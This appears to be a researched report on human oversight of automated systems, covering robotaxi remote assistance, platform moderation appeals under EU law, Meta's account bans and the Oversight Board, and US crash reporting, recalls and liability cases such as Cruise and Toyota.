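Driverless taxi companies rely on remote assistants but do not say how much. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The inquiry was the work of one senator's office and relied on what the companies chose to tell it, although School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* calls it a Senate investigation.

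Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which give more than 400,000 rides a week. With one agent for every 43 cars, nobody is watching each car continuously. Seventy people working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If a typical request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the agents could handle up to three or four requests per ride on average. The staffing is equally consistent with one request per hundred rides, so readers would need the request rate, which the companies withheld, to know how often agents help.

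Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo was the only company using agents abroad. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based response team can move a stopped car. Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

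The senator's report emphasizes latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's one-way latency averaged 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 for those overseas, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous when someone is steering a car remotely, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for giving advice. The agent's thinking time probably matters more than latency. A person who takes five seconds to answer adds 20 times as much delay as the overseas connection, and a school bus can extend its stop arms in that time.

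Every company also said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that if the advice would send it into something it has already detected. Wrong answers to the car's own questions are harder to reject, because it sends those questions when its software is uncertain. One example is the Waymo car that drove past a bus after an agent wrongly told it the signals were off. That agent was in Michigan, so neither distance nor a foreign licence is a likely explanation. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from this one mistake without knowing how many questions Waymo's agents answer.

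Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and says he is preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for latency and for the qualifications and location of staff, and would require companies to report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What is known about content reviewers

The best-known figures on reviewers are old. In a 2020 report for New York University's business school, Paul Barrett wrote that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers, who had to check about 3 million items a day. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg had admitted in 2018 that reviewers were wrong more than one time in ten, which would mean about 300,000 mistakes a day.

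Those totals work out to 200 items a day per reviewer, or nearly two and a half minutes per item over an eight-hour shift, far longer than the few seconds reported in Wagner's sources. Both figures could be true, since not everyone works every day and a long video takes much more time than a nude photograph, but an average can't show whether reviewers had enough time for the hard cases.

In the billion-post example, the classifier flagged 950,000 violations and 999,000 acceptable posts. Reviewers who checked every flag and were wrong about one in ten posts of each kind would still remove most of the classifier's mistakes.

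| | Violations removed | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 950,000 | 999,000 | 48.7% |
| Independent review | 855,000 | 99,900 | 89.5% |
| Reviewers approve half the flags unread | 902,500 | 549,450 | 62.2% |

The drawback of independent review is that reviewers wrongly clear 95,000 violations. The last row shows what automation bias would do. The reviewers are as capable as before, but they accept half the flags without checking, so they save only half as many acceptable posts, and wrongful removals rise from 99,900 to 549,450.

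Evidence from real work also suggests that people can resist a wrong score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child neglect see a computed risk score for each family. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubt that didn't come from the software.

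### Who takes the blame when review fails

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for operators taking the blame in place of designers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and early accounts blamed them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand in a situation that years of automated flying had left them badly prepared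 for.

In experiments on blame, Awad and colleagues (2020) had people judge descriptions of crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the human more than the machine, and blamed the machine less than when it alone had erred.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. The Philadelphia driver chose to drink and to drive 27 mph over the limit, and no change to the camera would alter that. The San Antonio case is harder to judge. The driver had 12 seconds and two warnings, so he had the control that the operators Elish describes lacked. But Ford could predict that some drivers would stop watching a car that steers itself well, and it chose a camera setting that counted a fifth of a second as attention. The driver can be at fault for looking away and Ford for making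 it easy, as both Uber and its operator arguably were in Tempe.

Whether a reviewer catches errors or only takes the blame for them depends largely on conditions the employer sets. Reviewers catch errors when they know something the software doesn't, have time to use it, see mistakes often enough to stay alert, and can make their decisions stick. If any of these conditions is missing, the company still has someone to hold responsible but less protection against errors. According to Discord, its reviewers judged the grid pictures correctly, but the bans stayed in place anyway.

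A driver supervising a reliable car on an empty motorway is in nearly the worst position to catch mistakes, because they are rare and leave only seconds to act. A reviewer handling an appeal is in nearly the best position, provided that the platform supplies the context and doesn't show the software's verdict first. Remote assistants fall between the two. A stopped car can usually wait for their answer, but they see only what the car sends and have to answer the question that the car's designers wrote.

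## Reasons and appeals for people whose posts or accounts are removed

A reviewer is well placed to catch a mistake on appeal only if the user knows what the platform objected to and can still reach the appeal form. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story from The New York Times. Meta hadn't pointed to any particular post, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ваш аккаунт в Instagram могут заблокировать без объяснений*.

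Because the business was in Portugal, EU law gave Hanson more than that message suggested.

### The route under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to send a statement of reasons whenever it restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers removals and bans. It also covers cutting off payments and demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The statement has to reach the user by the time the restriction starts, and it must give:

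- what the restriction is, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts the platform relied on and, where relevant, whether someone reported the content
- what use the platform made of automation, both to find the content and to decide about it
- the law or term that the content broke, and why the platform thinks so
- how the user can challenge the decision.

All of this must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". A notice that says only "fraud and deception" names a rule but gives no facts, so the user can do little except deny the charge. Tumblr's statement that automated means "may have been used" also falls short, because the company knew whether it had used them and the user didn't.

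The duty to explain removals has an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, because explaining each removal to a spammer would be pointless. But a platform that mistakes a real business for a spammer may also wrongly conclude that it doesn't have to explain the removal, and the business then never gets the explanation that would have exposed the mistake.

Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Software alone may make the original decision, but not the decision on a complaint, which qualified staff must supervise.

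Meta's practice is hard to establish from outside. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. The company was aiming for at least 90 per cent automation in some categories by the end of the year. Accounts of what Meta promised in March conflict. Constantin reports that Meta said AI would take on more of the appeals, while RBC-Ukraine reports that it promised people would keep the final say on them.

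These figures don't prove that Meta breaks Article 20, because "review requests" may include more than appeals and the Article covers only users in the EU. But the Article's wording allows very little human supervision. An employee who approves a batch of the model's refusals without opening them has technically taken part, and a user would have no way to tell.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. RBC-Ukraine gives two German examples, User Rights and Platform Control. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform has to cooperate but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. Meta's message to Hanson was therefore true only of reviews inside Meta. Article 20 also requires platforms to tell people who lose a complaint about these outside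 bodies.

People appeal to the platforms themselves far more often than to outside bodies. The European Commission has reported that by early 2026 users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and that platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

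That 52 per cent covers an unusual group of people, who had mostly lost once already and were determined enough to continue. An overturn rate can also reflect platforms' failure to cooperate rather than bad moderation. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, said in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Many of those were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send it the content, so they don't show whether the posts broke any rule.

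Complaints to regulators suggest that the statement of reasons, the first step, is often inadequate. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, and RBC-Ukraine reports that the most common complaint was that platforms restricted accounts or services without adequate reasons. The regulator opened 26 proceedings.

Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the EU's public database. The contradictions that Trujillo and colleagues found there in late 2025 had appeared before. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days, in late 2023, and found that platforms only partly followed its structure and that X's entries conflicted with its own transparency reports. Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and found that platforms cited their own terms, rather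 than the law, for nearly all their decisions. The original form made it easy to be vague because one of its categories, "scope of platform service", could cover almost anything a company did not want to host.

Since nobody can link an entry to a particular post, the database doesn't help someone like Hanson.

### Bans for child exploitation

The most damaging complaints come from people whom Meta has banned for alleged child sexual exploitation. Athenia Rodney has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta banned the group's accounts over alleged exploitation material, though she says everything she posts is family friendly. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

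Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts. If they posted prohibited material, Meta's software may have classified the material correctly but attributed it to the wrong person. Improving the classifier wouldn't prevent that mistake. Someone would have to check the login records to catch it, and an appeal reviewer sees those only if the platform provides them.

Meta bans people for sharing images of child abuse even once, because under a system of warnings someone could share them several times before losing the account, and each copy harms the child again. US law also requires platforms to report apparent child abuse images to a national clearinghouse that works with the police. This duty makes false accusations more serious, because a report may include the user's details.

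Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts also said that the company's new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. According to El HuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error*, Meta didn't say what study produced these figures. Even if they are right, wrongful bans could have increased if the tools missed enough fewer violations to offset them.

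| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 200 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| New software | 220 | 60 | 27 | 87 |

The software catches 10 per cent more violations and makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes, but it wrongly removes 35 per cent more acceptable posts. Meta could settle the matter by publishing separate figures for the two kinds of mistake.

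Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts that The New York Times raised. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new models. But people like Hanson and Rodney had asked Meta to look again, and the appeals process had failed to correct the original mistake, whichever tool made it.

A platform can enforce its rules strictly and still offer a strong appeal. It can lock an account as soon as its software finds a suspected child abuse image, then have a person check the image and the recent logins before making the ban permanent. The delay doesn't put children at further risk, because the account is already locked.

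### The Oversight Board's ruling on a disabled account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, is its first ruling on a permanent ban. The Board had reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, but most of its other cases had concerned individual posts. Meta referred the case, which involved an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third made a sexual accusation against her without evidence.

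The Board agreed with the ban. It treated the bullseye posts as credible threats to shoot the journalist, and noted that warnings hadn't changed the man's behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days.

However, those restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta told the Oversight Board that it temporarily suspends Facebook accounts for breaking its rules, but not Instagram accounts. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do, so most people face no real penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. The Board suggested stopping offenders from posting for a fixed period.

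Meta's rules were also unclear. A user can lose an account by collecting strikes, which expire after a year, or by committing one "egregious" violation. The Board found that Meta's pages don't clearly distinguish an egregious violation from a merely "severe" strike. According to one page, a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, but another page put the number at ten. Meta's reviewers also lacked a clear framework for deciding what was egregious. The Board thought this might explain why they had repeatedly failed to act on the threats.

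Meta reviewed the bullseye posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then missed them on the first review. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Rodney, who was trying to undo a ban, also got a result only when somebody with influence contacted the company.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's conditions. Many were never told why they were banned or couldn't appeal, and some lost an appeal within moments of submitting it. Others opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that Meta advertises as including round-the-clock support, and still got no useful help. Some then lost the new account, because Meta forbids people it has banned from opening another. These people chose to write in, so their comments can't show how common such experiences are.

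In response, the Oversight Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. Platforms should promptly tell users which rule they broke and what part automation and any government request played in the decision. Users should be able to see this information and appeal even after losing the account. They should also be able to argue their case in writing, and human reviewers should give priority to borderline cases. The Board objected to appeals that put the same inputs through the same automated process. Software that scored an image as abuse will probably do so again, but a user's statement that hackers had the account gives the reviewer new information to check.

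The principles aren't binding. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations, which would only have obliged Meta to respond. Meta promised to implement the decision in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), posted when the Board took the case, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. Engadget wrote in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that it was unclear whether Meta planned any substantial changes. McConnell, a Board member, was more positive in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. He credited Meta with doing more than most of its competitors, including launching an AI assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and how to appeal.

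This case is an odd choice for examining wrongful bans because the ban was plainly justified. The account holder made no statement to the Board, and the people who said Meta had banned them by mistake appear only in the comments. McConnell wrote that the Board still had no mandate to take account cases in general, so it could not rule on those people's bans.

The next case, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), has a similar limitation, because Meta referred this one too and the user never appealed. Announced on 2 December, it concerns an Instagram account that Meta banned over a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and a racial slur in its name. The account had posted nothing else, so the Board will have to consider when a name or a picture is enough for a permanent ban. The Board has said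 it expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases.

### Political accounts in October 2026

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and its administrators couldn't use it for several hours after that.

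Wallace reports that Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. The second explanation may well be right, but the change shows a weakness in any duty to give reasons immediately, because the company may not yet have diagnosed the error. A platform could deal with this by sending a corrected statement once it knows more.

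In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent before the runoff on 25 October, which Lula won. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors. After the electoral court intervened, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Prosecutors told the court that the errors had varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. An innocent fault could also affect candidates differently, for instance if one campaign's advertisements resembled a known fraud, so the court would need the reason for each restriction to distinguish favouritism from error.

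In a statement on 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. They asked why the coalition wasn't in cross-check, a programme that guarantees human review before Meta acts against certain important accounts. They also said that Meta should have passed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to expert reviewers. They criticised Meta for publishing counts of its activity, such as accounts removed, but no measure of how well its enforcement works during elections. The Board had asked for such a measure after Brazil's 2022 election.

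Cross-check might have kept the No Kings account up, but it helps only the people on its list, which won't include an English teacher. The two-hour promise in Brazil shows that Meta can provide quick human review when a court is watching.

When platforms don't explain removals, people are also more likely to suspect bias. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reported that Meta's unexplained bans often affected queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse the company of censorship. As with Tumblr's bans, a list of affected accounts can't establish censorship, but Meta can't easily rebut the accusation while it withholds the reasons for individual bans.

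### Why appeals measure error poorly

Platforms often present successful appeals as evidence of how many mistakes they make. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal against 4 per cent of the removals, and the platform reverses 30 per cent of those appealed, about the rate in the Commission's figures.

| What happened | Posts | Known to be wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| User appealed and won | 12,000 | 12,000 |
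| User appealed and lost | 28,000 | None, if the reviewers were right |
| Nobody appealed | 960,000 | Unknown |

If u is the share of unappealed removals that were wrong, then

total mistakes = 12,000 + 960,000 × u.

The appeals data can't determine u. The platform made 12,000 mistakes if every unappealed removal was right and 972,000 if every one was wrong, so its error rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 97.2 per cent. The upper end is absurd, but the appeals data can't rule it out.

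Unappealed removals may have been wrong less often than appealed ones, because people who know that they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. If the error rates were the same, there would be 300,000 mistakes, but the true figure could be much lower. Other people don't appeal because they don't notice the removal, can't read the notice, or think that appealing is useless, and their posts may be just as acceptable as those of the people who won.

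Comparing platforms by their number of successful appeals can favor the one with the worse appeals process. Suppose two platforms each wrongly remove 60,000 posts. One sends clear notices, so a fifth of the affected users appeal, and all 12,000 appeals succeed. The other hides its appeal form, so only a twentieth appeal, and all 3,000 appeals succeed. The second platform then appears to make a quarter as many mistakes as the first.

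A random sample solves most of this problem. The platform picks 1,000 of the 960,000 unappealed removals at random and has people judge them again without seeing the original decision. Suppose they find that 50, or 5 per cent, were wrong. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0135,

so the true share is probably between 3.65 and 6.35 per cent. Adding the 12,000 known mistakes gives a total of roughly 47,000 to 73,000. At five minutes a post, the work would take one reviewer about two weeks.

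The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which removals are sampled. If the new reviewers wrongly label 2 per cent of the correct removals as mistakes, that alone adds about 18,000 to the estimated number of mistakes, so a second person should check every removal they label as a mistake. The sample would also provide little information about small groups. If 1 per cent of the removals were in Kiswahili, the sample would contain about ten of them, and the platform would need a separate sample for that language.

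Appeals are an even poorer guide to wrongful bans than to wrongful removals, since a ban can cut the user off from the appeal form. In its June principles, the Oversight Board asks platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and at whose request, broken down by region and language. Those numbers would show how often Meta bans people for child exploitation, but not how often those bans are mistaken.

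### Legal rights to an explanation

The DSA is the EU law written for moderation, but people have also tried to use others, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR allows some significant decisions to be solely automated, for instance when a contract requires it, but the person can usually still insist that a human review the case and hear their side. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

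In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how different data would have changed the result, might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

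Whether these rights apply to moderation depends mostly on how seriously the decision affects the user. Losing one holiday photograph is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but losing the account that provides a family's income probably does. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to X, which had automatically made a user's account harder to find after he posted about the EU's proposed law on child abuse material. He used the account for his work, and the court considered the effect significant enough. This was a first-instance ruling in one country, so other courts may disagree.

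A user in Hanson's position could rely on both laws. Under the DSA, Meta should tell her which post broke which rule. If software alone banned her, the GDPR could also require Meta to explain how it used her data, for example by saying that the account would have stayed open without one particular payment link. But if a member of staff made the decision, even a poor one, Article 22 would not apply and Meta would not have to give most of this explanation.

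Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, covering an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Content moderation isn't on the list, so Article 86 would not have helped Hanson. Even for the listed uses, the right may not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Someone could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on a category of system whose main rules haven't started.

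### How much a platform should tell

Fuller reasons can help abusers. The Board wants Meta to publish the number of strikes that leads to a ban, but a persistent harasser could then stop one strike short and wait for the old ones to expire. Publishing the number is probably still right, because people who break a rule by accident need to know how close they are to a ban, and Meta can ban someone for a single serious threat regardless of their strikes. Meta has more reason to withhold the signals that link a banned person to a new account, because someone who learned that Meta had recognised their phone would buy another. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets would work here too. Meta would show the evidence to a dispute body and give the user only the conclusion.

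Privacy sometimes justifies leaving details out of an explanation. Article 17 allows a platform to name the person who reported a post only where strictly necessary, since a harasser might retaliate against them. To protect the journalist, the Board left details out of its June decision. In child exploitation cases, a platform can't send the user the image, but it can say when the image was uploaded and from which kind of device. With those details, Rodney would have known where to look for the intruder.

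Making appeals easy also creates a security risk. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A thief can make much the same claim as a locked-out owner, so a system that accepts owners' claims too readily will accept thieves' claims too. This risk is a reason to check identity carefully, which may require a human reviewer, but it does not justify refusing the appeal.

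Cost is the weakest objection, at least for bans. McConnell says that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, but people wouldn't have to review most of them, because few operators of fake accounts would go through an identity check to appeal. If, to use invented figures, Meta banned 2 billion accounts a year, the owners of one in 200 appealed, and each appeal took a reviewer ten minutes, the reviews would take about 1.7 million hours. That is the work of roughly 930 full-time staff, at a company that reported revenue of $201 billion last year.

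Platforms receive far more appeals against removed posts than against removed accounts, so they may need software to sort the post appeals and grant the obvious ones. The people whose appeals the software refuses need a human reviewer the most, and there are fewer of them than people who appeal.

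## Outside investigation, evidence and liability

When a platform refuses an appeal, it is reviewing its own decision, but after a serious automated-driving crash, people outside the company responsible for the vehicle also investigate. In the United States, two federal agencies and a civil court may all examine the same crash, and they can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other because they ask different questions.

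| | NTSB | NHTSA | Civil court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent a repeat | Find safety defects and get them corrected | Decide whether one party owes another money |
| Access to evidence | Can inspect vehicles and subpoena records | Can order companies to report crashes and answer questions | Can order each side to hand over relevant evidence |
| Standard of proof | No fixed standard, as board members vote on the cause | Needs only a suspicion to investigate, but must prove a defect to force a recall | More likely than not, and often higher for punitive damages |
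| What it can impose | Nothing | Recalls and civil penalties | Damages |

The National Transportation Safety Board depends partly on the companies it investigates, because few outsiders can read their logs. It makes them parties to the investigation, as it did with Waymo, and lets them contribute engineers but not lawyers. A company therefore helps interpret the evidence about its own product. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but claimants can use the facts its investigators gather.

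NHTSA is concerned with groups of vehicles. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect can exist when a significant number of vehicles fail in normal use, including misuse the company could have expected. One crash therefore seldom proves a defect, and a defect can exist even when the driver made a mistake. The two agencies sometimes investigate the same behaviour. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that both are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

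NHTSA also enforces written vehicle standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. In September 2026 it began an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

### How NHTSA learns about crashes

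Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and last until April 2028. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't omit a crash just because the system switched off before impact.

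| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag firing, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck had to remove a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
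| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. NHTSA publishes most of each report. Companies can claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash, but an outsider would need these three details more than most to diagnose what went wrong. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

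Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency often didn't follow up on these reports for several days, and companies usually phoned about the worst crashes without waiting for the form. NHTSA expects the changes to the reporting rules to cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected most to the end of reporting for Level 2 crashes that only required a tow.

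That objection seems stronger than any complaint about the deadline. A report that arrives four days later still reaches NHTSA, but the agency may never learn of a crash that nobody has to report. The order also depends on companies knowing about their cars' crashes, and Ford often didn't. Tesla receives much more data from its cars, but the Associated Press' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reported that NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

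The order also doesn't cover dangerous behaviour unless it ends in a crash, so it didn't require Waymo to report that its cars were passing school buses. NHTSA can investigate such behaviour, but somebody else has to notice it, as the school district in Austin did with its bus cameras.

### From crash reports to a recall

Avride runs automated cars in Dallas and Austin, with an operator in the driver's seat, and has carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025. Its 2026 recall shows how reports of mostly minor crashes can lead to an investigation.

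| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Avride reports a series of crashes to NHTSA |
| 5 January to 26 March | It releases three software updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways movements |
| 27 April | The last of the three has reached every car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 26 June | NHTSA sends Avride detailed questions |
| 7 August | Avride replies |
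| 13 August | Avride's safety board decides that the old software warranted a recall report |
| 19 August | Avride files the report, covering 223 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) reports 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Investigators watched video of every crash and saw cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Most of the crashes only damaged property, so NHTSA probably learned of many of them from the monthly reports. The same number of minor crashes involving a Level 2 system might not have led to any reports.

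Avride had finished the main repair nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation, so the recall didn't repair the cars. But NHTSA's questions led the company to review the crashes together with its records of near misses and of operators taking over. Those records matter because a crash report exists only when both the software and the operator failed. After NHTSA started asking questions, Avride also began installing another update, which warns the operator of a likely collision during a sideways movement, though the company may have already planned it.

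The public documents omit much of the diagnosis. Avride explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its system could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence" in some situations. This describes the symptom but not why the system was confident. The report covers only sideways movements, although NHTSA was also investigating failures to slow down and collisions with stationary objects.

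Avride and NHTSA also differ on some details. Avride refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA counted 16 crashes. Avride also says that three updates together solved the problem, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), limits the recall to software older than the first update. If the letter is right, any similar crash between January and April had a different cause. Avride could settle this by publishing which software each car was running when it crashed.

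### Toyota and what the investigators could see

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals could stick. Some drivers blamed the electronic throttle instead, so NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration. They added that this didn't rule one out, because nobody could test software that complex for every possible error.

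Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard different evidence. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped out of control as she left a highway in 2007. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, had examined Toyota's source code with colleagues under strict security. He testified that corrupting a single bit of memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle and also ran some of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault. NASA had understood that the car's memory could detect and correct such errors, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's could not.

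Barr couldn't prove that this error had happened in Bookout's car, because it would have left no trace. The plaintiffs relied on the error as the best explanation of the other evidence, including a long skid mark. Philip Koopman, who later criticised Waymo's driver model, also testified for them. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

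The verdict and NASA's report are compatible. NASA looked for a fault it could demonstrate, while the jury had to decide whether a fault had more likely than not caused a particular crash. The verdict doesn't show that software caused the incidents in the other complaints. In most of the crashes whose recorders NHTSA read, the driver had not braked, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

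### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had clear evidence that its car had dragged a pedestrian but left this out of its report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Its staff also showed officials a video of the whole event without pointing out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that poor internet connections may have stopped some officials from seeing the dragging in the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

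The company later paid $112,500 to a California regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little for a business on which General Motors had spent billions, and losing its permits did the company much more harm.

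NHTSA had also opened a defect investigation, which it ended in January 2025 without taking action, noting that Cruise had recalled its software and stopped operating on public roads (Claims Journal, 2025). General Motors had decided to close the business a few weeks earlier. Any further findings about the software would have come too late to change Cruise's cars, but they might have helped other companies, which also have to decide when a car should pull over after a collision.

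### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

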